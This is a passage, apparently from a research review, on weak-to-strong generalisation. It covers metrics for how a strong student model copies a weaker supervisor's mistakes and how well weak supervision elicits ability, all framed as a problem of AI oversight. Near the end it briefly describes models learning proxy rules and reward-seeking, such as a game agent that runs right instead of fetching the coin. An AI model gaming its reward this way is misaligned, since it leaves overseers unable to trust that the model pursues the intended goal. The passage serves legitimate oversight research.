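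Standard test sets may also overstate how well label-free methods work. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, point out that these sets often have three properties that make the task easier. No feature is more salient to the model than truthfulness, the training data are balanced between the possible answers, and every item has an answer the model can give. They built datasets that each lacked one of these properties and found that no technique did reliably well on any of the three kinds. Weak labels may help more on such data, because they could steer the model away from a salient but irrelevant feature. A fair comparison therefore needs some tasks where the intended answer differs from the one the model would most naturally give.

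### Giving the true labels to the strong model

Most weak-to-strong experiments use true labels to train the supervisor. The experimenter could have given those labels directly to the strong model instead. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, compare the two options with the outperforming ratio:

outperforming ratio = error of the strong model trained on the few true labels / error of the student trained on weak labels

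The weak labels are the better choice when the ratio is above 1. Below 1, it would be better to skip the supervisor and train the strong model on the true labels, which also takes less computing. If the manager had learned his colour rule from 20 correctly tagged pots, and the botanist would make only 8 errors after studying the same 20, the ratio is 8/15, or 0.53, so it would have been better to give her the pots directly.

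Dong and colleagues studied this ratio mathematically and in simulations where each model predicts a number from a limited set of features. Random noise in the few true labels causes errors in the supervisor. In their analysis, the student inherits these errors where its features overlap with the supervisor's. Where they don't overlap, the errors act like random noise and average out as weak labels are added.

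In one simulation, the student used 100 feature dimensions and the supervisor used 200. When they shared 90, the student outperformed its supervisor but not the strong model trained directly on the true labels. PGR was positive even though the weak labels were the wrong choice. When they shared only 10, the student could outperform both, given enough weak labels, but direct training eventually overtook it as the number of true labels grew.

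The outperforming ratio is of practical use to anyone who has a small, reliable set of labels, such as a few hundred answers checked by specialists. It does not measure how much of the strong model's ability remains unused, because it does not compare the student with a ceiling. A student with a ratio of 2 can still perform far below what the strong model could do.

### Easy training items and hard test items

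People may also be able to label easy items correctly but not hard ones. The question then is whether training on the easy items is enough. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measure this with the supervision gap recovered:

supervision gap recovered = (easy score − untrained score) / (hard score − untrained score)

All three scores come from the same strong model on the same hard test items. The easy score is measured after training on easy items, the hard score after training on hard items, and the untrained score zero-shot. The floor is therefore the strong model's own untrained score. Hase and colleagues chose it because, in their experiments, the untrained strong model did much better than a trained weaker model. If the weaker model had been the floor, ability that the strong model already showed without training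 would have counted as a gain from training.

Llama-2-70b and other open models usually recovered between 70 and 100 per cent of the gap on science, general knowledge and mathematics questions. They recovered less when the jump in difficulty was larger. On college-level science and mathematics questions, ten examples from eighth-grade science recovered 74 per cent of the gap, and ten from third grade recovered 57 per cent.

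The ceiling in these experiments is modest. Hase and colleagues trained the reference model on as little data as the model trained on easy items, with at most ten examples in a prompt or 160 for most of the fine-tuning, to keep the comparison fair and leave enough hard items for testing. A result of 100 per cent means that easy items were as useful as the same small number of hard ones.

Chess again gives a less encouraging result. Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to easy puzzles, and these models did better than the zero-shot models on the test set as a whole. But on puzzles rated 2000 or above, which are hard for most players, they did about as well or slightly worse, so the training recovered essentially none of the gap there. Averaging over puzzles of all difficulties would have hidden this.

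### Tasks where no one has the answers

All these comparisons rely on true labels, which will be missing in the case that matters most, when a model is better than every available human at a task. A developer could still prompt the strong model zero-shot, run a label-free method, train a student on human labels, and count how often the resulting models disagree. But nobody could calculate the models' accuracy or measure a ceiling, so success could only be estimated indirectly.

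Hase and colleagues warn that their findings, which come from tasks with known answers, may not extend to questions such as unsolved scientific problems, where almost no amount of human effort produces reliable labels. The decline they found between eighth-grade and third-grade examples is a reason to take this warning seriously, because the gap between what people can label and what the model can do may be much wider than the gap between those grades.

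Treating the best available expert labels as true would create a different problem, because a model trained on them could fall well short of its real ability. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that people who have or are studying for a PhD get up to 40 per cent of some specialised physics problems wrong. In their own tests, training on easy items with 10 per cent of labels wrong gave better results on hard questions than training on hard items with 20 per cent wrong. The model trained on easy items would therefore score above a ceiling set by the model trained on hard items.

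Preference data already have this problem, because the only labels are human judgements. Wen and colleagues trained one model on labels from individual annotators and another with ICM, using Alpaca, a set of requests with pairs of responses. The model trained on human labels agreed with the majority vote of four people on 65.5 per cent of test pairs, and the ICM model agreed on 68.0 per cent. If the human-label model were the ceiling, the ICM model would have a PGR above 1. The researchers could see that training on human labels had left some ability unused because the four votes gave them a better standard to test against. They could not have detected this on a task that no panel could judge.

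## Measuring how far the student copies its supervisor's mistakes

Two students with the same PGR can differ widely in how many of their supervisor's mistakes they repeat, as Ruth and Owen did in the garden centre. Repeating mistakes also matters for improving the method. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), a study of which weak labels to trust, recent theory attributes part of the remaining gap between students and ceilings to systematic mistakes that students inherit.

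### Agreement in two parts

Total agreement between student and supervisor includes both the correct answers they share and the mistakes the student copies, so Burns and colleagues also measured agreement separately on the items the supervisor got right and the items it got wrong. Agreement on the items the supervisor got wrong is the error-copying rate.

If a task has only two possible answers, these two rates determine the student's accuracy. Let a be the supervisor's accuracy, p the agreement where the supervisor is right, and q the error-copying rate. Where the supervisor is right, the student is right only if it agrees. Where the supervisor is wrong, the student is right only if it disagrees. Therefore:

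student accuracy = a·p + (1 − a)(1 − q)

total agreement = a·p + (1 − a)·q

Suppose the supervisor scores 70 per cent and the ceiling is 90 per cent. Student A has p = 0.95 and q = 0.60, while student B has p = 0.86 and q = 0.39. On 1,000 test items, their results are:

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right, student right | 665 | 602 |
| Supervisor right, student wrong (new mistakes) | 35 | 98 |
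| Supervisor wrong, student right (corrected mistakes) | 120 | 183 |
| Supervisor wrong, student wrong (copied mistakes) | 180 | 117 |
| Student accuracy | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Total agreement | 84.5% | 71.9% |
| PGR | 0.425 | 0.425 |

Student A repeats 63 more of the supervisor's mistakes than student B, but it makes 63 fewer new ones.

Subtracting one formula from the other gives a useful shortcut:

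total agreement − student accuracy = (1 − a)(2q − 1)

Agreement is higher than the student's accuracy only if the student repeats more than half of the supervisor's mistakes. The formula also gives q when a paper reports only the two accuracies and the total agreement. For student A, agreement is 6 points higher than accuracy, so q = 0.60.

The formulas fail when there are more than two possible answers, because the student can then disagree with a wrong supervisor and still be wrong. In chess, for example, the student may avoid its supervisor's bad move by playing a different bad move.

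### What the students copied in 2023

Burns and colleagues found that naively finetuned students had high agreement with their supervisors on every task and at every model size, often well above the supervisor's accuracy. A student that repeated none of its supervisor's mistakes would agree only when the supervisor was right, so agreement above the supervisor's accuracy means the student copied some errors.

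Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found this surprising, because training rewarded all the students for matching the weak labels and the larger ones had more capacity to do so. They suggest that pretrained models may find it hard to fit the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data is limited.

Larger students may copy fewer of their supervisor's errors simply because they know more. On a two-answer task, the error-copying rate is one minus the student's accuracy on the items its supervisor got wrong. A larger model should get more of these items right, which lowers the rate even if the model is no worse at imitation.

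Lower agreement is not always an improvement. On chess puzzles, larger students also agreed less with their supervisors, but with the smallest supervisors the students' accuracy hardly rose, so they must have made more mistakes of their own.

The confidence loss, which gives weight to the student's own answers during training, reduced agreement mainly on the supervisor's mistakes. In a few of the language settings where it worked best, agreement fell below the student's accuracy. By the formula above, those students repeated fewer than half of their supervisor's mistakes.

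### Overfitting in a single pass

A student can overfit to weak labels before it finishes its first pass over the data. Overfitting usually means that a model memorises particular training examples, often after many passes over the same data, and does worse on new ones. But a weak supervisor's mistakes follow patterns, and a student can learn a pattern without seeing any example twice. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student that simply fitted the weak labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly, with a PGR of zero.

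On the preference data, where training was a single pass, the student showed signs of copying its supervisor's mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on true labels often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the pass. When the two were close in size, accuracy typically rose throughout.

Another measure of copying is the early-stopping gap. The experimenter saves versions of the student during training, then picks the one that scores best on true labels and the one that agrees best with weak labels on separate data. The gap is the difference between their PGRs. It is only a diagnostic, because it needs true labels.

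On the language tasks, stopping by weak labels gave a student about 10 percentage points of PGR behind the best version. This was still better than not stopping early, which left the student about 15 points behind. On the preference data, the final version was about 5 points behind the best. The confidence loss helped here too, cutting the early-stopping gap from about 15 points to about 5 for language students far larger than their supervisors.

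The gap is slightly too large if the best version scored highest partly by luck, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge. It can also miss copying altogether. A student that imitates its supervisor from the first steps of training never has a better earlier version, so its gap could be close to zero.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found a similar rise and fall in a mathematical study of small image networks. When data were plentiful, the student corrected its supervisor's labels early in training, but further training could make the student worse.

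Errors with no pattern seem to do less harm. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) covers image classifiers whose training labels include many unpredictable errors. Large, deep networks did best on new images after fitting all their training labels, including the wrong ones, and stopping early did not visibly help. These networks and tasks differ from those in weak-to-strong experiments, so the comparison is only suggestive. But the result makes sense if the harm comes from mistakes the student can learn as a rule and apply to new items.

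*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) makes this idea exact for students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels. In the paper's main case, the student inherits the part of its supervisors' error that it can represent and filters out the rest. The supervisors' accuracy therefore does not determine how much error the student inherits. In one example, the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

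Removing some of the wrong labels gives more direct evidence that they hold students back. On GSM8K word problems, Shi and colleagues raised PGR from 0.07 to as much as 0.99 by training only on questions that the supervisor answered consistently. Stricter filtering made the labels even more accurate, but beyond a certain point the students got worse. On the MATH competition problems, this happened because the filter had removed too many hard questions. The average difficulty of the remaining questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share on counting and probability fell from 10.8 to 4.3 per cent.

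### Correcting for chance

Two accurate models often agree even if their mistakes are independent. Two such models that are each right 90 per cent of the time on a two-answer task agree on 82 per cent of items, because they are both right on 81 per cent and both wrong on 1 per cent.

A measure called error consistency corrects for this. It counts how often two models are both right or both wrong, and compares that with what independent models of the same accuracy would do:

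error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

expected = a·s + (1 − a)(1 − s)

Here, s is the student's accuracy. Error consistency is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that are right and wrong on exactly the same items. Students A and B both have an expected agreement of 0.7 × 0.785 + 0.3 × 0.215 = 0.614, so error consistency is 0.60 for A and 0.27 for B.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* extends the measure in two ways. Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement, while the new measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), treats them as disagreement. CAPA also uses the models' probabilities instead of only their final answers. If one model gives "yes" a probability of 99 per cent and another gives it 51 per cent, their final answers match, but CAPA counts this as an agreement of only about 0.51. It puts these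 quantities into the same formula as before:

observed = average over items of the sum, over all options, of (model 1's probability × model 2's probability)

expected = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1)

where m₁ and m₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct answer. On a two-answer task without probabilities, CAPA is the same as error consistency.

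*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) offers a more intuitive way to read these scores. Suppose one model copies the other's answer with a fixed probability and otherwise answers independently. If the two models are equally accurate, error consistency equals the probability of copying.

Error consistency has a lower maximum when the student and supervisor differ in accuracy. If the supervisor is 70 per cent accurate, a student at 78.5 per cent cannot score above 0.78. A student that reaches the 90 per cent ceiling cannot score above 0.41, even if its supervisor also made every one of its mistakes. A student can therefore look less similar to its supervisor just because it is more accurate.

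Klein and colleagues recommend testing on a set in which the reference model, here the supervisor, answers exactly half the items correctly. An experimenter with an answer key can easily choose such a set. On a two-answer task, error consistency then simplifies to p + q − 1, which equals the copying probability regardless of the student's accuracy. The value is 0.55 for student A and 0.25 for student B.

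If this model of copying were accurate, student A would be copying 55 per cent of its answers and getting 89 per cent of the others right, compared with 25 per cent and 81 per cent for student B. Student A might then be more capable than student B despite copying more, and it would have more to gain from a training method that reduced copying. Real students do not copy at random, so these figures are only a rough guide.

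The scores are also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues with a true error consistency of 0.5, the 95 per cent confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 test items. They recommend bootstrapping and say the same considerations apply to CAPA.

### Similarity before training

A supervisor and a strong model may make similar mistakes even before weak-to-strong training begins. *Great Models Think Alike* tests whether this similarity predicts how much the student will gain. The researchers used 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the original language tasks and trained the students with the confidence loss. They measured the gain from the strong model's initial accuracy, so this gain is not a PGR.

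Students gained more on tasks where they had been less similar to their supervisor. The correlation between CAPA and the gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models. The weaker figure is the better guide, because a strong model that starts with low accuracy has more room to improve and is also likely to appear less similar to its supervisor.

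The researchers acknowledge that even that figure does not show that dissimilarity causes the gain. Similarity varied much more between tasks than between pairs of models, so some other property of the tasks could affect both similarity and the gain. The researchers also left out three weaker supervisors because some of their students had lost accuracy, so the result may not hold for very weak supervision.

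Their explanation is that the two models have learned different things. To test this, they grouped the test items by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model answered correctly, then measured the student's accuracy on each group. The approximate shares below follow from the average accuracies they report.

| Supervisor | Ceiling model | Share of test items | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
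| Right | Right | 76% | 97% |
| Wrong | Right | 10% | 72% |
| Right | Wrong | 3% | 42% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 11% | 12% |

When the supervisor was right and the model trained on true labels was wrong, the student was right 42 per cent of the time, so following the supervisor sometimes led it to correct answers that training on true labels had not elicited. A method that stopped the student from following its supervisor at all would lose this benefit. When both models were wrong, the student was right 12 per cent of the time, but this may be mostly luck, since training on a different random half of the data changes about 11 per cent of answers.

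On items that only the ceiling model got right, the student repeated 28 per cent of the supervisor's mistakes. On the items it had trained on, the figure was 44 per cent. A student can fit a wrong label without making the same mistake elsewhere, so researchers should measure copying on new items.

### Shared mistakes without copying

The same results show why an error-copying rate needs a baseline. The ceiling model never saw a weak label, yet by these averages it made about half of the supervisor's mistakes, compared with about 60 per cent for the student. Much of the apparent copying may come from items that are hard for both the student and the supervisor. The ceiling model had also trained on the same labelled examples as the supervisor, which may have made their mistakes more alike.

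Shared mistakes are common among language models in general. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, the expected figure would be 33 per cent. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

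Some wrong options are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026) account for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* by using other models as a baseline. For each pair among 38 models, they calculate how often two of the other 36 give the same answer when both are wrong on a question. They combine this rate with the pair's own error rates to get the agreement expected by chance. Pairs still tended to share more wrong answers than expected.

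In a weak-to-strong experiment, the ceiling model can serve as the baseline. If the ceiling model makes 50 per cent of the supervisor's mistakes and the student makes 60 per cent, the ten-point difference is better evidence of copying than the 60 per cent alone.

### Mistakes of the student's own

A low error-copying rate does not by itself show that a student is accurate. A student that always gave the opposite answer to its supervisor would never repeat a mistake, but if the supervisor were 70 per cent accurate, the student would be only 30 per cent accurate. The error-copying rate is therefore informative only alongside the rate of new mistakes, 1 − p, which is 5 per cent for student A and 14 per cent for student B.

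Neither rate shows what the student has learned instead of its supervisor's habits. Student B's 98 new mistakes might be unrelated slips, or they might all follow from a rule that nobody intended. A botanist at the garden centre might sort plants by whether they grow wild in forests or open country. This is probably a better guide to light than leaf colour, so she would avoid many of the manager's mistakes. But she would still put a sun-loving plant from a forest clearing in the shade, even if he had tagged it correctly.

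## How the kind of weak error changes the score

Whether a student picks up its supervisor's mistakes depends partly on the kind of mistake. Suppose the manager of the garden centre tags 70 per cent of pots correctly. If he gets the rest wrong because he goes by leaf colour, the botanist can learn his rule and apply it to new plants, which would leave her with a PGR near 0. If he makes just as many errors because he is tired and sometimes picks up the wrong tag, there is no rule to learn, and her PGR could be close to 1.

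### Errors the student can reproduce exactly

Burns and colleagues tested this by building a supervisor that the student could imitate perfectly. They ran science questions from SciQ through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its internal activations, a long list of numbers for each question. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of these numbers. The supervisor's probe used only the first part of the list, while the student's probe used that part and more. The student could therefore match every answer its supervisor gave by putting no weight on the extra numbers.

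The supervisors learned from 10,000 questions with true labels and then labelled another 13,000. Students trained on these labels were hardly more accurate than their supervisors. They agreed with their supervisors well more often than the supervisors were correct, so they had learned many of the supervisors' errors.

The researchers then took the true labels and flipped enough of them at random to match the supervisors' accuracy. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels. Finally, the researchers combined the two kinds of error by taking one supervisor's labels and flipping some at random. The students did about as well as that supervisor had before the flips, so training had removed the random errors but kept the supervisor's own.

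### Why random errors average out

Suppose each label has the same chance η of being flipped, whatever the item. If a share p of some group of similar items should be labelled "yes", the share that actually gets this label is

share labelled yes = (1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = η + (1 − 2η)p

With η at 0.3, a group of items whose correct label is "yes" gets 70 per cent "yes" labels, and a group whose correct label is "no" gets 30 per cent "yes" labels. The majority label is right in both groups, so a student that learns the general pattern gives the right answers. More labels make the majority clearer.

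Random errors still make labels less useful. In *From Theory to Decision Rule*, Xu, James and Ryu (2026) value a noisy label by how much information it carries about the true one. For yes-or-no questions with 30 per cent random errors, their formula values each label at 0.12 of a correct one, so it takes about eight to replace one correct label. But in their analysis, adding more labels with independent errors never hurts.

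The manager's colour rule puts the wrong tag on every dark-leaved plant that needs sun, so the majority label for this group stays wrong however many trays he tags.

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, worked out how much of the error remains in a simple case where the target is a linear function of the input. A noisy supervisor gives the target's value plus random noise. A biased supervisor uses a slightly different function. The student fits the weak labels, but training also pulls it with strength r towards what the strong model did originally. For a biased supervisor, the student's expected squared error is at least

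(1/(1 + r))² × supervisor's squared bias + (r/(1 + r))² × original model's squared bias

plus a further term that is never negative. With no pull (r = 0), the student inherits all of the supervisor's squared bias. With r = 1, a quarter of each squared bias remains. The number of weak labels does not appear in the formula, so collecting more cannot remove this error. With a noisy supervisor and no pull, by contrast, the student's estimate is unbiased, though it takes more data than it would with true labels.

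*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion for a wider class of models. Training on biased weak labels does not converge on the target, and neither does label refinement, in which the strong model rewrites the weak labels before training on them. The researchers describe a procedure that would converge but say it may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

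These results do not rule out a high PGR, because a student can do much better than its supervisor without reaching the target. They also depend on assumptions about how the strong model's original behaviour differs from the intended behaviour. Other theorists have made different assumptions and proved that training on weak labels can work well.

Accuracy is a poor guide for choosing a supervisor if the student inherits some kinds of error more than others. In a simulation by Li and Cai, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. They leave open whether the same happens with real supervisors.

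### Labels flipped by rule

Burns and colleagues also compared several kinds of error on their language tasks. For each dataset, they began with the true labels and flipped enough of them to match the accuracy of a particular weak model. They chose which labels to flip in five ways:

- at random
- on the longest questions
- on the shortest questions
- on the items where the ceiling model was least confident
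- on the items that the ceiling model got right with the most confidence

The last rule deliberately makes the labels contradict what the strong model knows best. The researchers trained students on each set of labels and on the weak model's real labels.

PGR varied widely between these sets, even though all were equally accurate. When the errors were on the longest questions, which is an easy pattern to learn, students began to copy them much sooner than they copied the errors in real weak labels. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

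Experimenters can therefore easily get a high PGR by choosing convenient errors. Burns and colleagues warn that students generalise well from labels with random noise, but that such noise is very unlike the human error they want to study. A training method that does well on randomly flipped labels may do much less well on labels from a weaker model or a person. When the researchers added random noise to real weak labels, students imitated the labels less well early in training but ended up no more accurate.

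Errors made by real models are not always worse than random ones. Xu and colleagues used BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions, to label three sets of medical images. They compared networks trained on these labels with networks trained on labels that had the same share of random errors. The networks trained on BiomedCLIP's labels had a ROC AUC 0.09 to 0.11 lower on tissue slides and 0.08 to 0.20 lower on skin images, but 0.03 to 0.04 higher on chest X-rays. The chest X-ray task had 15 categories, and BiomedCLIP's labels only distinguished normal X-rays from abnormal ones, but this still gave some information about many of the diseases. This was not a weak-to-strong experiment, because the networks were smaller than BiomedCLIP.

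### Misleading backgrounds

Real supervisors often go wrong by relying on a spurious correlation, in which a feature usually accompanies the right answer but does not determine it. Leaf colour is one example, and the background in animal photographs is another, because cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts. A classifier that relies on the background does well on most photographs but badly on a minority, such as those of cows in deserts.

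Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, found that how well the student does compared with its supervisor depends on both the data the supervisor learned from and the data it labels for the student. In their mathematical model, the student always beats its supervisor if the minority group makes up the same share of both datasets and there are enough weak labels. If the shares differ, the student's advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and it can disappear even with unlimited weak labels.

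For example, suppose the minority makes up 40 per cent of the supervisor's training data, 10 per cent of the data it labels and half of the test data. If the student and supervisor represent backgrounds in completely different ways, the error caused by the background is proportional to (0.5 − 0.4)² = 0.01 for the supervisor and (0.4 − 0.1)² = 0.09 for the student. When the two groups differ enough, this larger error outweighs the student's other advantages.

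Liu and colleagues then tested pairs of image models on four datasets with misleading features, such as the backgrounds in photographs of birds. In some tests, the supervisors learned from heavily skewed data, in which the minority group made up 5 per cent or less. On average, students beat these supervisors when the data the supervisors labelled for them had the same skew. To the researchers' surprise, this advantage shrank as the labelled data became more balanced, probably because balanced data contain more of the items that a biased supervisor gets wrong. When the supervisors had learned from balanced data, students instead gained more as the minority group's share of the labelled data rose.

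The same supervisor and student can therefore get different scores depending on which unlabelled items the experimenter collects. Retraining can make up for some of this. When the researchers retrained students on the items the students were most confident about, using a loss that penalises confident disagreement with a weak label less heavily, average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons.

### Supervisors on unfamiliar material

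In most weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor labels the same kind of data it learned from. But people supervising advanced AI may have to judge material unlike anything they have seen. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues compare this to a radiologist who misreads scans from an unfamiliar machine (*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, 2025).

In one experiment, a supervisor trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs labeled photographs from ImageNet-C, which contains the same kinds of picture with 19 types of corruption. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 types. PGR was rarely as high as on uncorrupted photographs.

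They also tested natural changes in the data, with AlexNet as supervisor and the larger DINO model, ViT-B/8, as student. The PGRs below are calculated from accuracies averaged over ten runs.

| Images | What changed for the supervisor | Supervisor | Naive student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife (iWildCam) | Camera location | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% | 0.06 |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | Hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% | 0.03 |
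| Satellite images (FMoW) | Time | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% | −0.01 |
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | Nothing | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% | 0.61 |

The rows differ in subject as well as familiarity, so we can't tell from the table alone whether unfamiliarity caused the low scores. The ImageNet-C results are better evidence that it did because the subject stayed the same.

The effect was less clear for text. When Llama-3.2-1B supervised Llama-3.1-8B at judging the sentiment of Amazon reviews, PGR was 0.31 for familiar reviewers and 0.11 for new ones. But the gap for familiar reviewers was only 1.6 points, which makes that PGR very sensitive to noise. In a test on preference data, PGR was 0.22 when a supervisor trained on helpfulness labelled responses for harmlessness, and 0.23 when the supervisor was trained on harmlessness. The students of the supervisor trained on helpfulness had three times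 as much training data, which may have hidden some of the damage.

Jeon and colleagues improved the score by using several supervisors. Their method, RAVEN, starts with items on which all the supervisors agree and then learns how much weight to give each supervisor. With three supervisors, it raised the average PGR on the three unfamiliar image tasks from 0.02 to 0.16, which still left most of the performance gap.

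### Answers seen in pretraining

Scores may also be high partly because the strong model's pretraining text includes human work on similar tasks, a problem that Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage.

Their experiment with photographs was partly meant to address this concern, because the DINO students had never seen labels for any classification task. The students still recovered roughly half of the gap, so weak labels can elicit an ability that a model acquired only indirectly.

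That was a favourable case, however. In the tests by Jeon and colleagues, the same DINO model recovered almost none of the gap on wildlife, tissue slides and satellite images. Its features must have contained much of the information it needed, because its ceilings were high even though the researchers trained only a linear classifier on top of them. Training on labels from a supervisor that lacked knowledge of these domains did not bring that information out.

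Two theoretical studies from 2026 examine what pretraining contributes. Yao and colleagues represent each model as a direction in a space with very many dimensions, where a model improves as its direction approaches the target's. A strong model that starts in a random direction makes almost no progress with the amount of data they consider, even with true labels, and ends up worse than the weak supervisor. Pretraining on unlabelled data can give it a starting direction near enough to the target for weak labels to help. From there, training is certain to pull the student towards the target as long as

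μ × distance² > φ × distance

where μ is the strength of the pull and φ is a limit on the supervisor's bias. The condition holds only while the distance is greater than φ/μ. The student improves at first and then stalls at a level set by its supervisor's bias.

The researchers then studied saved checkpoints of two open language model families, Pythia and OLMo, and found that students did better when their internal activations represented concepts more clearly as single directions.

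Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assume that pretraining has narrowed the candidate features to a small set that contains the right one. The student then learns from the weak labels which one to use. The number of examples it needs depends on the size of that set, not on the much larger number of input dimensions. The accuracy that Awano and Suzuki can guarantee for the student is again limited by the supervisor's errors.

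Both theories depend on the model having learned structure closely related to the task during pretraining. Neither requires pretraining to have included answers to the task, which fits the result with photographs. However, both studies use idealised data, and they cannot show whether future models will hold knowledge beyond human understanding in such an accessible form.

### When imitation is easy

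The other concern, which Burns and colleagues call imitation saliency, is that future models may imitate people more easily than today's students imitate smaller models.

To test an extreme version of this, the researchers added a sentence after each question in which someone offers the weak supervisor's answer as an opinion and asks what the student thinks. The student could then match every weak label just by reading that sentence. With naive finetuning, the added sentence lowered the average PGR across tasks from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, the average fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although students still recovered a meaningful part of the gap on several tasks.

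This experiment exaggerates the problem, because no future model will be given its supervisor's answer in every question. But students trained on labels from linear probes had no such hint, and they also gained little. In both cases the students did badly because their supervisors were easy to copy. Burns and colleagues suspect that if two strong models were equally good at a task, the one better at imitating its supervisor would usually generalise less well after naive finetuning.

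In the ordinary experiments, by contrast, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports that students generalised more like a strong model trained on true labels than like their supervisors. This may be partly because a small model is hard to imitate. If so, the PGRs from these experiments overstate how well human supervision would work, and the confidence loss is not a reliable safeguard, since most of its benefit disappeared when copying became trivial.

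### People as weak supervisors

The direct test would use human labels. Burns and colleagues left this for later work and suggested eight- or nine-year-old schoolchildren as one possible source. The blog-post experiment by Wen, Ankner and colleagues did use human labels, but its annotators were barely better than chance, so it provides little evidence about people who are usually right but make consistent errors.

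Many studies of human error use simulated errors. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, fine-tuned language models on labels from simulated annotators of differing skill. Their method treats each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess, and it estimates each annotator's reliability without true labels. It beat ordinary fine-tuning on the same noisy labels in 152 of 162 configurations, by 5 points on average. But random guesses are the easiest errors to average out. If most annotators shared a misconception, their errors would not be random, and the method's main assumption would fail.

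Some researchers who use models in place of people make a similar point about their own work. The supervisors in RAVEN's main tests differed only in their random seeds, and Jeon and colleagues doubt that this captures how much human annotators differ, particularly in fields that need expertise. Guo and Yang's method gives more weight to labels that the supervisor gives consistently, but they say it does not fully deal with the subjectivity and variability of human labels. A person with a firm but mistaken belief would give the same wrong answer every time, so the method would give that answer more weight.

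To test how much the kind of error matters, an experimenter could ask people to label items with known answers, then make two more sets of labels with the same error rate, one with random errors and one with a small model's errors. Training the same student separately on each set would show which kind of artificial error, if either, gives a PGR close to the one from human labels.

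## Tests that separate the intended goal from what the labels reward

A student can do well on a test by following the wrong rule if that rule usually gives the right answer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions two well-known examples. Researchers rewarded a game-playing program for collecting a coin that always lay at the right end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. A classifier meant to detect pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray.

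A conflict test can expose a rule like this. The experimenter trains the model on items where two rules give the same answers, then tests it on items where they differ to see which rule it follows. In the game, moving the coin would be enough to make the two rules differ.

### How the wrong rule can score 95 per cent

Suppose the garden centre manager gives the botanist only trays on which his colour rule happens to be right. Every tag is correct, but the trays don't show whether she should sort by leaf colour or by light. Of the 1,000 pots in the test, the two rules agree on 950 and disagree on the other 50, which have misleading leaves.

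| What the botanist learned | Right on 950 ordinary pots | Right on 50 misleading pots | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by leaf colour, with no slips | 950 | 0 | 95% |
| Sort by light, with 6% slips | 893 | 47 | 94% |

The colour sorter learned the wrong rule and gets every misleading pot wrong, but she has a higher overall accuracy and a higher PGR than the light sorter. The manager uses the colour rule himself, so he also scores 95 per cent. If the ceiling is 99 per cent, the colour sorter's PGR is 0 and the light sorter's is −0.25.

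Guessing would get about 25 of the 50 misleading pots right, so a score of zero means that her answers consistently follow another rule. A score near 50 per cent is harder to interpret, because she might be guessing or following each rule some of the time. With so few items, the standard error at that score is also about 7 percentage points. Building a large set of conflict items is better than relying on the few that turn up in an ordinary test.

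The error-copying rate is a rough conflict test in which the rival rule is "give the supervisor's answer". Keeping only the items the ceiling model gets right would sharpen the test by removing most items that are hard for any model.

In most of the experiments below, the training labels are correct, so both rules fit them equally well. Weak labels fit the supervisor's rule better, so a student that passes a conflict test after training on correct labels could still fail after training on weak ones.

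### Following instructions or choosing familiar text

Reward models are a natural subject for conflict tests because developers use them to train assistants. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) asked whether a reward model trained on easily checked responses learns to judge instruction-following or something that usually accompanies it.

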